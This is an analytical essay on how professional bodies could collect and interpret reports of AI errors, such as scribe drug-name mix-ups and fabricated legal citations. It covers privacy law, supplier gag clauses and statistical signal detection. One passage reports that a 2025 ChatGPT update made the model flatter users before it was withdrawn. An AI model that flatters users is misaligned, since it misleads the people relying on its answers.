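Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025) that an AI reporting system must suit the interests of the people expected to use it. They would make reporting mandatory only for narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest voluntary, because broad or vague duties can discourage reporters or flood the system with poor reports. They base this proposal on other industries, and nobody has tested it on AI.

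Mandatory reporting has a mixed record even for severe events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, but the hospitals reported only five. The sample is tiny, but the hospitals already had these events on file, so failure to notice them cannot explain the gap. British doctors have a duty to report device incidents, yet they too have filed few Yellow Card reports about AI. A duty might still help an employee who wants to report against her employer's wishes, since she can say that she had no choice.

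Aviation addresses fear of punishment by offering limited immunity to people who report. The effect of immunity alone is hard to measure, because NASA's scheme also offers confidentiality and most of the scheme's reports now come through airlines. No medical regulator or American bar appears to have offered such immunity for AI errors. Even if a regulator waived its own penalties, a patient could still sue, so this kind of immunity would not address the RACP's concern.

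Training is the best-supported way to increase reporting. García-Abeijon and colleagues cite several studies in which workshops or lectures increased reports of side effects. The increase faded with time, so they recommend repeating the sessions. Professional bodies already run continuing education and could add material on reporting AI errors at little cost. Whether this would increase reports of AI failures is untested, and it would help least with errors that people don't notice.

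The case for feedback and payment rests mostly on what professionals say they want. In 14 studies, an average of 22% of respondents thought that reporters should receive money or another reward, but this does not show that rewards would lead them to report more. Payment is also a poor fit for AI scribes, because a doctor could find several trivial errors a day, and paying for each would soon bring in more reports of misheard words than staff could read. Feedback avoids this problem, though someone has to write it. ECRI promises to tell people what it found, but it has not shown that this brings in more reports about AI.

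A button inside the software would address the lack of time more directly. When a doctor changes hydralazine to hydroxyzine, the scribe could display a button to confirm that she was correcting an error. One tap would save the draft, the correction and the software version. The Medical Republic reports that scribes have no consistent button of this kind, and suggests that suppliers have little commercial reason to collect error rates that might alarm buyers.

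The nearest test is a two-month pilot in 2024, which Taylor and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. Thirty-one physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and could use a short survey to record omissions, wrong inclusions, hallucinations and bias, and to score potential harm from 0 to 5. They completed it for 356 notes, or 4.7%. Fox and colleagues note that accidental omissions, the most common problem, appeared in 18% of the rated notes. A sample of that size can reveal common errors but would probably not include a rare confusion between two drugs. One tap should get more responses than a survey, although no published trial appears to have compared them. Taylor and colleagues also obtained the supplier's figure for how much of each note physicians had edited. This required no effort from the physicians but could not distinguish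 errors from changes of style.

A button might also give the doctor a new worry, because its log would show that she knew the scribe was unreliable if she tapped the button often, or that she let an error pass if she missed one. Many doctors wouldn't trust the log until suppliers settled who can read it.

Software could also look for the errors that doctors miss. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested a method that lists the facts in a consultation's transcript and checks whether each one is in the note. On notes from commercial scribes, it flagged 45 of 87 with a confirmed omission, but also 39 of 174 in which the earlier search had found nothing wrong. With that many false alarms, doctors would soon start dismissing the warnings. A professional body could instead run the method on a sample of notes, have clinicians check what it flagged, and compare the confirmed errors with the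 reports it had received. This would give it a first estimate of how often AI errors go unreported.

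## What may a professional disclose about a patient, a client or an employer?

A doctor who has time to report an AI error and is not afraid to do so may still have to withhold some of the details. To reproduce an error, a developer often needs both the prompt (the text or audio the system received) and the output, and either may contain facts about a patient, a client or an employer.

Suppose a family doctor types this into a language model that her practice has approved: "Edith Carrow, 93, lives in Alston and weighs 41 kg. Her kidney function is poor (eGFR 22). She takes methotrexate 10 mg once a week for arthritis. On 4 March she came in with a urinary infection. Can I give her trimethoprim?" The model answers that a three-day course would be safe. In fact, the two drugs together can dangerously suppress the bone marrow, and poor kidney function adds to the risk. The doctor knows this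 and prescribes something else.

### Patients

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. They may disclose identifiable health information only with the patient's written authorisation or for a purpose the rule lists. One such purpose is reporting a problem with an FDA-regulated product to its maker. A clinic could therefore use this exception to send a patient's details to the maker of an AI scribe only if the scribe is a medical device.

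HIPAA does not restrict de-identified information. A clinic can de-identify a report by removing the identifiers on a fixed list, including names, small geographic areas and all parts of a date except the year, and by grouping ages over 89 as "90 or over". The clinic must also know of no way the remaining facts could identify the patient. Alternatively, a statistical expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small.

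British doctors have a common-law duty of confidence and must also follow data protection law. The GMC's guidance lets them disclose information with the patient's consent, when the law requires it, or when the public interest justifies it. They should use anonymised information if it will serve the purpose.

The doctor in the example could report the error in either country after removing the name, the town and the date and giving the age as "90 or over". She could keep the two drugs, the weight and the kidney result, which thousands of other patients might share. She should not send the full prompt to a membership association without the patient's consent. The public interest would be a weak justification for sending it, because the edited version would serve almost as well. In England and Wales, a body that needs identifiable records without consent can apply for approval under section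 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. Studies run through the British Paediatric Surveillance Unit have used this route.

An AI scribe's audio is harder to share than a typed prompt, because a voice can identify both the patient and the doctor.

### The American privilege for safety reports

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports that healthcare providers send to a patient safety organisation (PSO), a body the health department has listed for this purpose. HIPAA treats a PSO as a contractor of the provider, so the provider can include identifiable details without asking the patient.

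*Patient Safety Organizations and Patient Safety Work Product*, the implementing rules in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), bars courts and disciplinary bodies from demanding the protected material or admitting it as evidence. There are narrow exceptions, such as a criminal case in which a judge has first examined the material in private. The US health department (HHS) can fine those who disclose it improperly.

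Most public or private organisations can apply to become a PSO, but not health insurers or bodies that license or accredit providers or enforce healthcare law. A state medical board is therefore excluded, although a separate unit of it could apply under extra restrictions. A specialty society can apply, but a PSO's primary activity must be improving patient safety, so a society that mainly runs courses and examinations would have to create a separate unit and keep the unit's data away from the rest of the society. The unit would also need contracts with at least two providers within two years. Radiation oncologists avoided this work by having an existing PSO hold the data for RO-ILS.

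The privilege covers the report but not the patient's medical record or other original information. The health department explained when it issued the rules, in *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (Federal Register, 2008), that providers can generally still use those records to meet their other reporting duties. A patient's lawyer could therefore still demand the signed note, and probably the scribe's draft if the software had kept it.

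A provider or patient safety organization (PSO) can pass a finding to an AI developer in three ways, each with a drawback. First, the provider can send protected material to a company that must report to the FDA about a regulated product, and the material stays privileged. Only the provider can use this exception, and it does not apply to an AI scribe that the FDA does not regulate. Second, the PSO can send material if every provider identified in it agrees in writing. Third, the PSO can send a version that does not identify the patient, the provider or the reporter. That version loses its privilege, though the original keeps it.

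De-identifying a report under these rules normally means removing the day and month of the event. This is less of a loss in reports of AI failures, because the developer mainly needs to know which version of the software was running. The report can include a version number that hundreds of clinics share, but it would have to omit one that is unique to a single hospital's customised system, since that would identify the hospital.

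### Clients

American lawyers have a broader duty of secrecy. Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which bind lawyers where a state has adopted them, covers all information relating to the representation of a client, whatever its source. It applies even to facts in public court records. A lawyer may reveal such information if the client gives informed consent, if carrying out the client's work implies permission, or if one of a short list of exceptions applies, such as the need to prevent a reasonably certain death.

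The closest guidance for AI reports is the American Bar Association's *Confidentiality Obligations of Lawyers Posting to Listservs* (Formal Opinion 511, 2024), which covers email lists where lawyers ask one another for help. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent to post a question, even a hypothetical one, if readers are reasonably likely to identify the client or the situation.

An earlier opinion, from 1998, was more permissive about consulting a single lawyer at another firm. A lawyer could usually describe a case anonymously without the client's consent if the colleague would keep it secret and the consultation would help the client. The American Bar Association declined to extend this permission to lists, because members may be strangers and one of them may represent the other side.

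Like a single colleague, the staff of a confidential scheme for AI errors could promise secrecy and check for conflicts of interest. But a report to the scheme would mainly help other lawyers' clients. It would be hard to argue that a client who hired a lawyer to fight an eviction had implicitly allowed her to disclose information to help improve a language model. The lawyer should therefore get the client's consent or write a report that does not identify the client.

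The lawyer who asked a model about a tenant's right to withhold rent could probably report the fabricated citation without her client's consent. Her question could have come from thousands of cases, and the invented decision contains nothing about her client. If she had pasted in the lease and her client's messages, she would need consent to include them in the report, and sharing them might weaken the legal privilege that keeps them out of court.

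Firms could ask for consent in the agreement a client signs at the start, but the opinion requires more than an added sentence. The client has to understand the material risks, which the lawyer may be unable to explain before knowing what she would disclose. The lawyer also usually cannot treat the client's silence as consent.

### Staff who learn about misconduct

Lawyers who run a reporting scheme might have to turn in another lawyer for what he admits in a report. Rule 8.3, in the version on the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Reporting professional misconduct*, requires a lawyer to inform the authorities if she knows that another lawyer has broken the rules in a way that raises a substantial question about his honesty or fitness. One careless citation might not meet this test, but lying to a judge about it could.

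Rule 8.3 doesn't require lawyers to disclose information protected by Rule 1.6 or anything they learn while taking part in an approved lawyers assistance programme, which typically helps with addiction or mental illness. According to the official comment reproduced in Kansas Courts' *Rule 8.3*, lawyers might otherwise hesitate to seek help from these programmes, which could lead to more harm to clients and to their own careers. Lawyers are likewise more likely to discuss AI errors if doing so won't start a disciplinary case.

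Some states already exempt programmes that have little to do with illness. Washington exempts consultations with the bar's ethics advisers, according to *Tough Call* (Washington State Bar News, 2022). The Oregon State Bar extends its exemption to the loss prevention programmes of the fund that insures Oregon lawyers against malpractice claims. These programmes are the closest model for an AI reporting scheme because they try to prevent mistakes before a client sues. An official comment published by the Minnesota Legislature also mentions other programmes that offer "assistance, support or counseling". A scheme that only collected data might not fit that description, but one that also advised lawyers on how to correct a filing would be more likely to.

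An exemption of this kind would neither let the reporter reveal a client's secrets nor stop a court from demanding the report. The Kansas comment leaves the confidentiality of information a programme receives to the programme's rules or to other law.

### Employers and the public

The confidential information an engineer holds mostly belongs to an employer or a client, and contracts protect much of it. The American National Society of Professional Engineers' code forbids members to reveal such information without consent, unless the law or the code allows it. The code also puts public safety first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

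An engineer who asks a language model for the shear strength of a concrete beam and gets an invented equation can report the question and the answer if neither contains anything about a project. If he uploaded a client's drawings, he should get permission or rebuild the problem with a made-up beam. Removing the client's name may not be enough, because other engineers could recognise an unusual stadium roof from its shape. This is why CROSS has the reporter check the edited text.

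Once the equation has been used in a building, the engineer must warn the people responsible for the building, and go to the authorities if they do nothing. A confidential report to a professional body could warn other engineers, but protecting the people inside that building requires giving its address to someone who can act.

Under British whistleblowing law, a contract cannot prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as one that reveals a danger to health or safety. The law protects disclosures to the employer and to listed bodies, mostly regulators, more readily than disclosures to anyone else. A report to an engineering institution would usually have to meet stricter conditions, even if the engineer making it is a member.

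### Contracts with software suppliers

Even if a report protects the patient's identity, the software's supplier may object to it. American hospitals had this problem with electronic health records (EHRs). In 2015 Politico obtained 11 contracts between suppliers and health systems and found that ten had clauses that could block disclosure of large amounts of information about the software, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Investigation reveals 'gag clauses' built into Epic, Cerner, Allscripts EHR contracts*. Suppliers replied that the clauses protected only intellectual property and that they rarely invoked them.

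Others thought the term "gag clause" was misleading. RealClearHealth's *Overcoming Contractual Barriers To EHR Research* (2015) cited lawyers who had negotiated hundreds of these contracts and had never seen a clause forbidding criticism. Doctors could complain publicly, but could get into trouble if their complaint breached ordinary terms on confidentiality and intellectual property. Those terms may hinder someone reporting a fault almost as much as a gag clause would, because a screenshot is often the clearest evidence and suppliers claimed screenshots as their property. *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination* quotes a senior hospital official who was not allowed to share the document in which the hospital's supplier set limits on publishing screenshots. WBUR (2019) reported that nobody had an official count of gag clauses when the government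 proposed banning them in 2019.

The ban came through the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and took effect in 2020. Under eCFR's *Communications*, a developer of certified health software may not restrict what people communicate about its usability, its security or their experience of using it. The developer may still set some limits, such as requiring people to share no more screenshots than they need to explain the problem, but it may not place any limits on reports of hazards to government agencies, healthcare accreditors or PSOs.

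Professional associations are not on that list. A doctor could still tell her college about a fault, but the developer could enforce the permitted limits on sharing screenshots and intellectual property. If the college had a PSO, she could send the PSO everything. An American medical college would therefore have two legal reasons to set up a PSO or work with an existing one.

ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022), a guide from the federal health IT office, confirms that the ban applies only to certified health software, which leaves an important gap for AI. The ban could cover an AI scribe that is part of a certified record system, but not a separate, uncertified product. The ban seems secure for now. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule from October, lists changes to five sets of conditions for developers, but not to the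 one on communications.

Some developers have told customers that they will not enforce the old terms, as ModMed did in its *Communication Condition of Certification Notice*. But doctors and researchers may not have changed their habits. The American Medical Association's *Can physicians openly discuss EHR issues?* (2025) cites a study that found screenshots in 7.6% of articles on EHR usability and safety before the ban and 7.5% after. The study counted journal articles, so it does not show whether doctors reported more faults privately.

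At least one AI supplier now uses a similar restriction. PointClickCare sells software to nursing homes, and the terms for its AI scribe, *Addendum to MSA* (2026), forbid customers to disclose "the results of any benchmarking or performance testing" to any third party. One doctor's report of a wrong drug name is probably not a test result. But if a nursing home checked 200 notes and found 12 wrong doses, the clause might prevent it from telling a professional body. That finding would be more useful than 12 separate reports because it includes the number of notes checked. The Cures Act rule could override the clause if the scribe were part of certified software.

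Nobody appears to have counted how many AI contracts contain such terms. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) present the first large empirical study of the terms for widely available AI tools. They note that users seldom read or understand these terms, which can shift legal risks and remove people's right to sue. A professional body could collect the contracts its members sign and publish a model clause that permits error reports.

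Suppliers can also limit scrutiny by refusing access. Lerner reports in Law360 Pulse that Stanford researchers said Thomson Reuters had refused them access to the legal research tool they asked to test. They tested another of its products, and a company spokesman then complained that they had used the wrong one. Lawyers who already subscribe to a tool can notice its errors without asking the supplier for access.

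### Removing details without ruining the report

The question about Edith Carrow shows how much a reporter can safely remove. The table compares three versions of the question, each sent with the model's answer.

| What the doctor removes | What is left | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The full question | Repeat it exactly |
| Name, town and date; the age becomes "90 or over" | Weight, kidney function, both drugs and the infection | Repeat it almost exactly and see the missed interaction |
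| All of that, plus the drugs, the diagnoses and the figures | "An older patient takes a medicine and has an infection. Can I give another medicine?" | Almost nothing, since the answer may even have been right |

The second version protects the patient and loses almost no useful detail. An anxious doctor might well send the third, so a scheme's instructions should cover what to keep as well as what to remove.

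Even careful redaction can hide the cause. The model might flag the interaction in a short question but miss it in a long one with many other facts, so someone who tested only the short version would find nothing wrong. The doctor can check this by reproducing the failure with an invented patient. She might make up a woman of 91 with the same drugs and similar kidney function, ask the question several times and report how often the model gets it wrong. She could then send the whole exchange. This takes longer, and it may not work if the supplier has since updated the model. With an AI scribe, she would have to act out a consultation.

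Rebuilding a case as a hypothetical suits lawyers because Rule 1.6 already allows this if it does not expose the client. But changing only the names in an unusual dispute does not make it anonymous.

A form with fixed choices and no free text would be safer and quicker. The doctor would select the product, the version, "missed drug interaction" and the two drugs. Forty such reports would reveal a recurring problem, but none would contain the wording that triggered it. Such a form, like the paediatricians' orange card, works best for problems its designers expected.

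The remaining option is for a trusted receiver to remove the identifying details, as NASA and CROSS do. The receiver can preserve more of the evidence than a nervous reporter would. But it has to hold confidential information, so it needs legal permission, secure systems and staff who understand the profession.

### Why rare cases stay identifiable

Many people take methotrexate, but if the patient had a disorder that only a few dozen people in Britain have, her age and diagnosis might identify her without a name. Lawyers' clients can be identified in the same way. UNC School of Government's *Confidentiality Obligations for Local Government Lawyers Participating in Listservs* mentions a listserv discussion about agreements between local governments on 911 services. A county's own lawyer has one client, so anyone who knew which lawyer had asked such a question would know which county it concerned.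 Formal Opinion 511 adds that the risk grows if the case is in the news or the readers belong to a small legal community.

Removing more detail from a report would protect people with unusual cases, but a model may be least reliable in those cases. A scheme could hold a report of a rare case until similar ones arrived and then describe them together. That could take years, which might be too long if the danger is serious. Asking the patient or client for consent is often better.

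Whether a report identifies someone also depends on who receives it. Most readers could not identify a doctor from a report that an AI scribe had written "hydralazine" instead of "hydroxyzine". But the scribe's supplier may be able to find the practice within minutes by searching its stored drafts for that correction. The patient loses little privacy, because the supplier already handles the patient's data, but the supplier may learn which doctor complained about it. A reporting scheme could reduce this risk by sending the supplier several reports at once, or by recreating the error in an example with invented facts.

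### Can a court demand the reports?

Outside the American system of PSOs, a professional body should assume that a court might order it to produce its records. English courts can order organisations that are not parties to a case to produce documents, and American courts can subpoena them. In England, the Health and Care Act 2022 protects most of the material that HSSIB holds for its investigations, but a medical college has no such protection. A professional body can promise a reporter that it will not voluntarily disclose confidential information, but that promise may not bind a judge.

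A body without legal privilege can protect reporters best by not keeping their names, as NASA does when it returns the identity strip. The body should ask any follow-up questions before a scheduled deletion date and then delete the names on that date, because destroying records after a lawsuit has become likely can bring penalties.

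## What can be learned from reports that are few and incomplete?

Even a scheme that protects its reporters well will receive reports of only some of the errors professionals see, and many of those reports will lack details. Drug regulators and epidemiologists have long worked with such reports, and their methods can help a professional body decide when a few reports justify an investigation. Those methods cannot be used to estimate a failure rate from the reports without other information.

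### How many reports to expect

Four quantities determine how many reports a scheme can expect:

expected reports = uses × failure rate × chance of noticing × chance of reporting

Suppose doctors use an AI scribe for 4,000,000 notes a month, and it makes one serious drug-name error per 100,000 notes. That is 40 errors a month. If doctors notice half of them and report 6% of those, the scheme would receive an average of 1.2 reports a month. The 6% is based on the median underreporting rate of 94% for side effects of medicines, and the other figures are invented.

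The actual number of reports will vary from month to month. If reports arrive independently, the number follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of receiving exactly k reports is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ is the expected number. With λ at 1.2, the chance of no reports in a month is 30% and the chance of at least three is 12%. Over a quarter, λ is 3.6 and the chance of at least three rises to 70%. If doctors reported 30% of the errors they noticed instead of 6%, λ would be 6 a month, and the scheme would have a 94% chance of at least three reports in the first month.

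A body that investigated whenever it got three similar reports in a month would also have false alarms. At an average of 1.2 reports a month, the chance of this happening at least once in a year is nearly 80%, even if the scribe never changes. Three reports in March are therefore poor evidence that the scribe got worse that month. Sequential tests allow for repeated checking by setting a stricter threshold. Gailmard and colleagues cite evidence from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, an American monitoring system, that continuous analysis of this kind detects problems faster.

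The count also cannot show which of the four quantities has changed. If a scribe made twice as many errors but its users reported half as often, there would still be 1.2 reports a month. An absence of reports is just as hard to interpret. If the expected number of reports in a quarter is three, there is a 5% chance of getting none, so a quarter with none suggests that the expected number was lower. If 3% of errors reach the scheme, three reports correspond to 100 errors in 12,000,000 notes, or one in 120,000. If only 0.3% reach it, a quarter without reports is compatible with one error in 12,000 notes. When the MHRA found no Yellow Cards about scribes in August 2025, it had published neither the number of notes nor the share of errors that doctors reported, so the result put no useful limit on the error rate.

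*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 50,123 consultations at a California hospital system in which 470 physicians used the AI scribe Abridge and could comment on each note. Only 55 physicians commented, and one of them wrote 151 of the 467 comments. A computer program sorted the comments by topic and grouped 72 under medication errors. Because the number of uses was known, a rate can be calculated, roughly one such comment for every 700 consultations. If each comment was correct and described a separate error, that would be a minimum error rate. The true rate could be many times higher, because physicians may correct an error without commenting.

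Another 67 comments concerned sleep medicine and appear to have come from one specialist. They show that the scribe had problems with sleep medicine, but not that it was worse there than elsewhere. They also violate the Poisson calculation's assumption that comments are independent, since they came from the same person.

### Comparing one tool with the others

Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a medicine, so they compare reports with other reports. The proportional reporting ratio asks whether one kind of problem makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a product:

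ratio = (a/(a+b)) / (c/(c+d))

Among the reports on one AI scribe, a is the number about a given error and b is the number about anything else. The letters c and d are the same counts for all other scribes. Suppose 12 of the 40 reports on one scribe concern wrong drug names, compared with 30 of the 300 reports on the others. The shares are 30% and 10%, so the ratio is 3.

Researchers usually want more than a high ratio before they call it a signal. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* required a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, a chi-squared value of at least 4, and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. The chi-squared value measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. The invented scribe meets all four criteria, with a chi-squared value of about 13 and an interval from 1.7 to 5.4.

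The ratio is still not a failure rate, because it doesn't include the number of notes. If a scribe made every kind of error ten times as often as its rivals, wrong drug names could make up the same share of its reports as of theirs, and the ratio would be 1. The ratio can also rise when a product improves. If the supplier fixed a formatting fault that caused 20 of the 28 other reports, 12 of the remaining 20 reports would concern drug names. The ratio would double to 6, even though the scribe got no more drug names wrong.

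The FDA moved its reports on medicines to a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, in March 2026. It warns users that "Rates of occurrence cannot be established with reports". Its disclaimer, quoted in the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, adds that the data alone cannot show whether rates change over time or differ between products. A professional body could therefore use a ratio of 3 to choose which AI scribe to investigate, but should not publish such ratios as a safety ranking.

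Comparing many products and errors at once will produce some high ratios by luck. Twenty scribes and ten kinds of error give 200 ratios, and a test with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm would flag about five of them even if all the scribes were alike. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* corrects for this statistically. Ratios based on very small counts are also unreliable, since one extra report can double them. *Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma* also uses methods that pull extreme results from sparse data towards the average, and treats its ratios as hypotheses rather than measures of risk or cause.

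Some evidence suggests that this screening is worth doing. The European medicines regulator, EMA, applied the ratio to old reports to see whether it could have begun investigating side effects sooner. According to PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring*, the method would have given earlier warning in about 54% of cases. But EMA had a database of reports from across Europe, and a college with 340 reports would have far less to compare.

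A professional body can conclude more from reports if it knows who uses a system. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. Suppose consultations through an interpreter make up 20% of an AI scribe's notes but 35% of the reports. They are over-represented by a factor of 1.75. That could mean more errors, or only that doctors who work with interpreters report more readily. If the body can assume that those doctors file at most 25% more reports per error than average, the error rate for these consultations must be at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times the overall rate. If they filed 75% more, the error rates might not differ at all. In tests on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, the method needed only part of the data to identify groups already known to suffer more harm.

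### Estimating the errors on neither list

If two sources collect errors separately, the overlap between them gives a rough idea of how many both have missed. Epidemiologists borrowed this method from ecologists, who count animals by catching, marking and releasing some of them and then catching a second sample. With n1 cases on one list, n2 on the other and m on both, the estimated total is:

total = (n1+1)(n2+1)/(m+1) − 1

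*Hepatitis A surveillance* uses this formula to estimate the number of infections from two sets of records. For an AI scribe, one list might contain errors that doctors reported, and the other might contain errors that pharmacists found when they queried prescriptions. Suppose the doctors' list has 60 errors, the pharmacists' list has 40, and 11 are on both. The doctors' list includes 11 of the pharmacists' 40 errors (about 28%), so it probably includes about 28% of all errors. The formula, which corrects for small numbers, gives a total of about 207. The two lists contain 89 different errors, so about 118 are on neither. The 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, from about 122 to 293.

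That interval accounts only for chance. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists the assumptions the method needs: the population is clearly defined, researchers can match cases reliably, neither list depends on the other, and every case has the same chance of getting onto a given list. AI errors would almost certainly violate the last assumption, because doctors and pharmacists are both more likely to record a dangerous error than a trivial one.

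Suppose, for example, that there were really 480 errors, 80 serious and 400 minor. Doctors report half of the serious errors and 5% of the minor ones, so their list has 40 serious and 20 minor errors. Pharmacists record a quarter of the serious errors and 5% of the minor ones, so theirs has 20 of each. If the two groups work independently, they will share about ten serious errors and one minor one. The lists again have 60 and 40 entries with 11 in common, so the formula again gives 207, less than half of the true total. The lists look more complete than they are because both groups catch serious errors more often than minor ones, which increases the overlap.

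Estimating serious and minor errors separately would help in this example. The formula gives about 77 serious errors, close to the true 80. For minor errors it gives about 220 instead of 400, because a single shared case is too few for a reliable estimate. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* deals with a similar problem in whooping cough, where milder cases are less likely to be recorded, and uses an estimator that gives only a lower bound.

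A report on one list may also affect whether the same error appears on the other. If a pharmacist who finds an error prompts the doctor to report it, the overlap grows and the estimate is too low. If doctors don't report an error because a pharmacist has already recorded it, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because researchers cannot test for such links with only two.

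Matching the lists is harder when both lack identifying details. *Capture–Recapture Method for Estimating Annual Incidence of Imported Dengue, France, 2007–2010* matched patients by date of birth, sex, postcode and the date of their blood sample, and de-identification would remove much of this information. A scribe could give each draft a random number for doctors and pharmacists to copy into their reports. Reports about the same draft could then be matched without naming the patient, provided the number stayed with the prescription.

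### Versions, runs and duplicates

A medicine usually keeps the same formula for years, so regulators can add up reports over a long period. But a supplier can change the model behind a scribe every month. If it did, each version in the invented case of 1.2 reports a month would have only a 12% chance of receiving three reports before it was replaced. Adding up a quarter's reports would restore the 70% chance, but might combine reports of a fault the supplier had already fixed with reports of one it had just introduced.

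Many users cannot see which version of a product they have. The supplier can often identify the version from the date and time of the note, so a scheme should ask the supplier before it deletes the date. It should also ask which underlying model each product uses. If several scribes run on one faulty model, the comparison group in the proportional reporting ratio will contain the same fault, and the ratio will stay near 1.

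Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so a failed attempt to reproduce an error is weak evidence that the report was wrong. If a prompt produces the error once in 20 runs on average, someone who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it, and would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A scheme that rejected every report it could not reproduce at the first attempt would reject many correct ones.

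A reporting scheme for AI errors should, as NASA does, merge duplicate reports of one event but keep separate events of the same kind apart. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of public source for failures and vulnerabilities of AI agents, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records. They note that the duplicates can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed, because the sources overlap and are not random samples. Applying the two-list formula to news sites that copy from one another would make their coverage look nearly complete.

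Software can do some of the sorting. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database to test a program that turns each text into numbers representing its meaning, then ranks known incidents by similarity to a new report. The correct incident was among the top three for 98.2% of the test reports, against 58.4% with a standard keyword method. But every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the result does not show how well the program would recognise a new incident. The reports were also mostly articles about distinctive public events, such as a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray. If two practices each reported the same kind of drug mix-up, their reports would look almost identical, and only details such as the date and the practice could show that they were separate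 events.

Sorting short comments by topic is less reliable. In the study of comments on Abridge, the first pass left 148 of the 467 comments ungrouped, although they clearly included safety problems. A second pass, after the researchers removed irrelevant groups, separated the errors better. A professional body could use software to suggest groups, but an expert would still need to read the reports, including the ungrouped ones.

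### Publicity and growing use

News coverage can increase the number of reports even when the software hasn't changed. If an article about drug-name errors led doctors to report 12% of the errors they noticed instead of 6%, the number of reports would double. Coverage can also distort the ratio. If the article named one scribe and its drug-name reports rose from 12 to 24 while all other reports stayed the same, its ratio would rise from 3 to 4.6. The FDA lists publicity and a product's time on the market among the factors that affect reporting.

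Some kinds of failure also get more publicity than others. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how complaints on social media led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025 that had made the model flatter its users. The fault affected many people and led to funny or alarming posts. A wrong steel dimension would be less likely to spread that way. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Reports from professionals could fill some of these gaps if the scheme did not rely on news stories to prompt them.

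Growing use also raises the count. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to separate harm from exposure, which they define as the opportunity for harm. An analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. She then estimates harm and exposure in two periods and compares their growth. When exposure is rising, the trend is "escalating" if harm per use is also rising and "mitigating" if it is falling. When exposure is falling, the trend is "concentrating" if harm per use is rising and "receding" if it is falling too. If the evidence is too weak to tell, the analyst should call the trend "unclassifiable".

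American regulators recorded 537 driverless car incidents involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But the estimated distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. The incident counts come from mandatory reports, but the 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated from company figures.

The framework's example of chatbots and self-harm is weaker. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that American users had about 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimate that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share of bad responses would have fallen from 60% to about 33%. But the harm estimates come from multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's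 own figures for how often its models responded badly, and applying the result to all chatbots. The estimated improvement therefore largely repeats OpenAI's own finding and doesn't independently confirm it.

Incident databases could not have supplied the answer. A search of the OECD's news-based monitor found 77 matching entries for 2025, but removing duplicates and general stories about the problem left only three individual cases.

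Comparing two periods is useful for a scheme that receives few reports, because unreported errors do not affect the trend if doctors report the same share of all errors in both years, such as 3%. But when reports are few, chance can still affect the trend. Suppose the scribe's use doubles from 4,000,000 to 8,000,000 notes a month while yearly reports rise from 14 to 20. Reports per note have fallen by about 29%, but chance alone could easily produce a drop of that size, so the right label would be "unclassifiable".

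### When a few detailed reports are enough

These calculations are unnecessary when a single report contains enough evidence to establish the fault, as it can for a fabricated citation or a wrong entry in a steel database. A scheme still needs a failure rate to compare products or judge how urgent a common fault is.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes 107 comments from users of the scribe Hyperscribe over about three months. The project team linked each comment to an investigation. In one case, it changed the model's instructions so that the scribe would distinguish past from current medication orders. Another investigation looked into why one patient's information had appeared in another's record, but the cause remained unclear. A fault like that deserves urgent attention after a single credible report, however often it occurs.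 Other comments were about features that worked as designed, so someone needs to check even detailed reports.

Statistics matter more when no single case can settle the question. A doctor who sees heart inflammation after a COVID-19 vaccination cannot tell from that patient whether the vaccine caused it. Dai and colleagues, who propose pooling individual reports, recount that doctors first noticed separate cases, and later analysis of vaccine reports showed that the added risk was mainly in younger men. An AI equivalent might be a medical scribe that omits slightly more symptoms when patients have a particular accent. Each omission could be an ordinary slip, and only a comparison across many notes would reveal the pattern.

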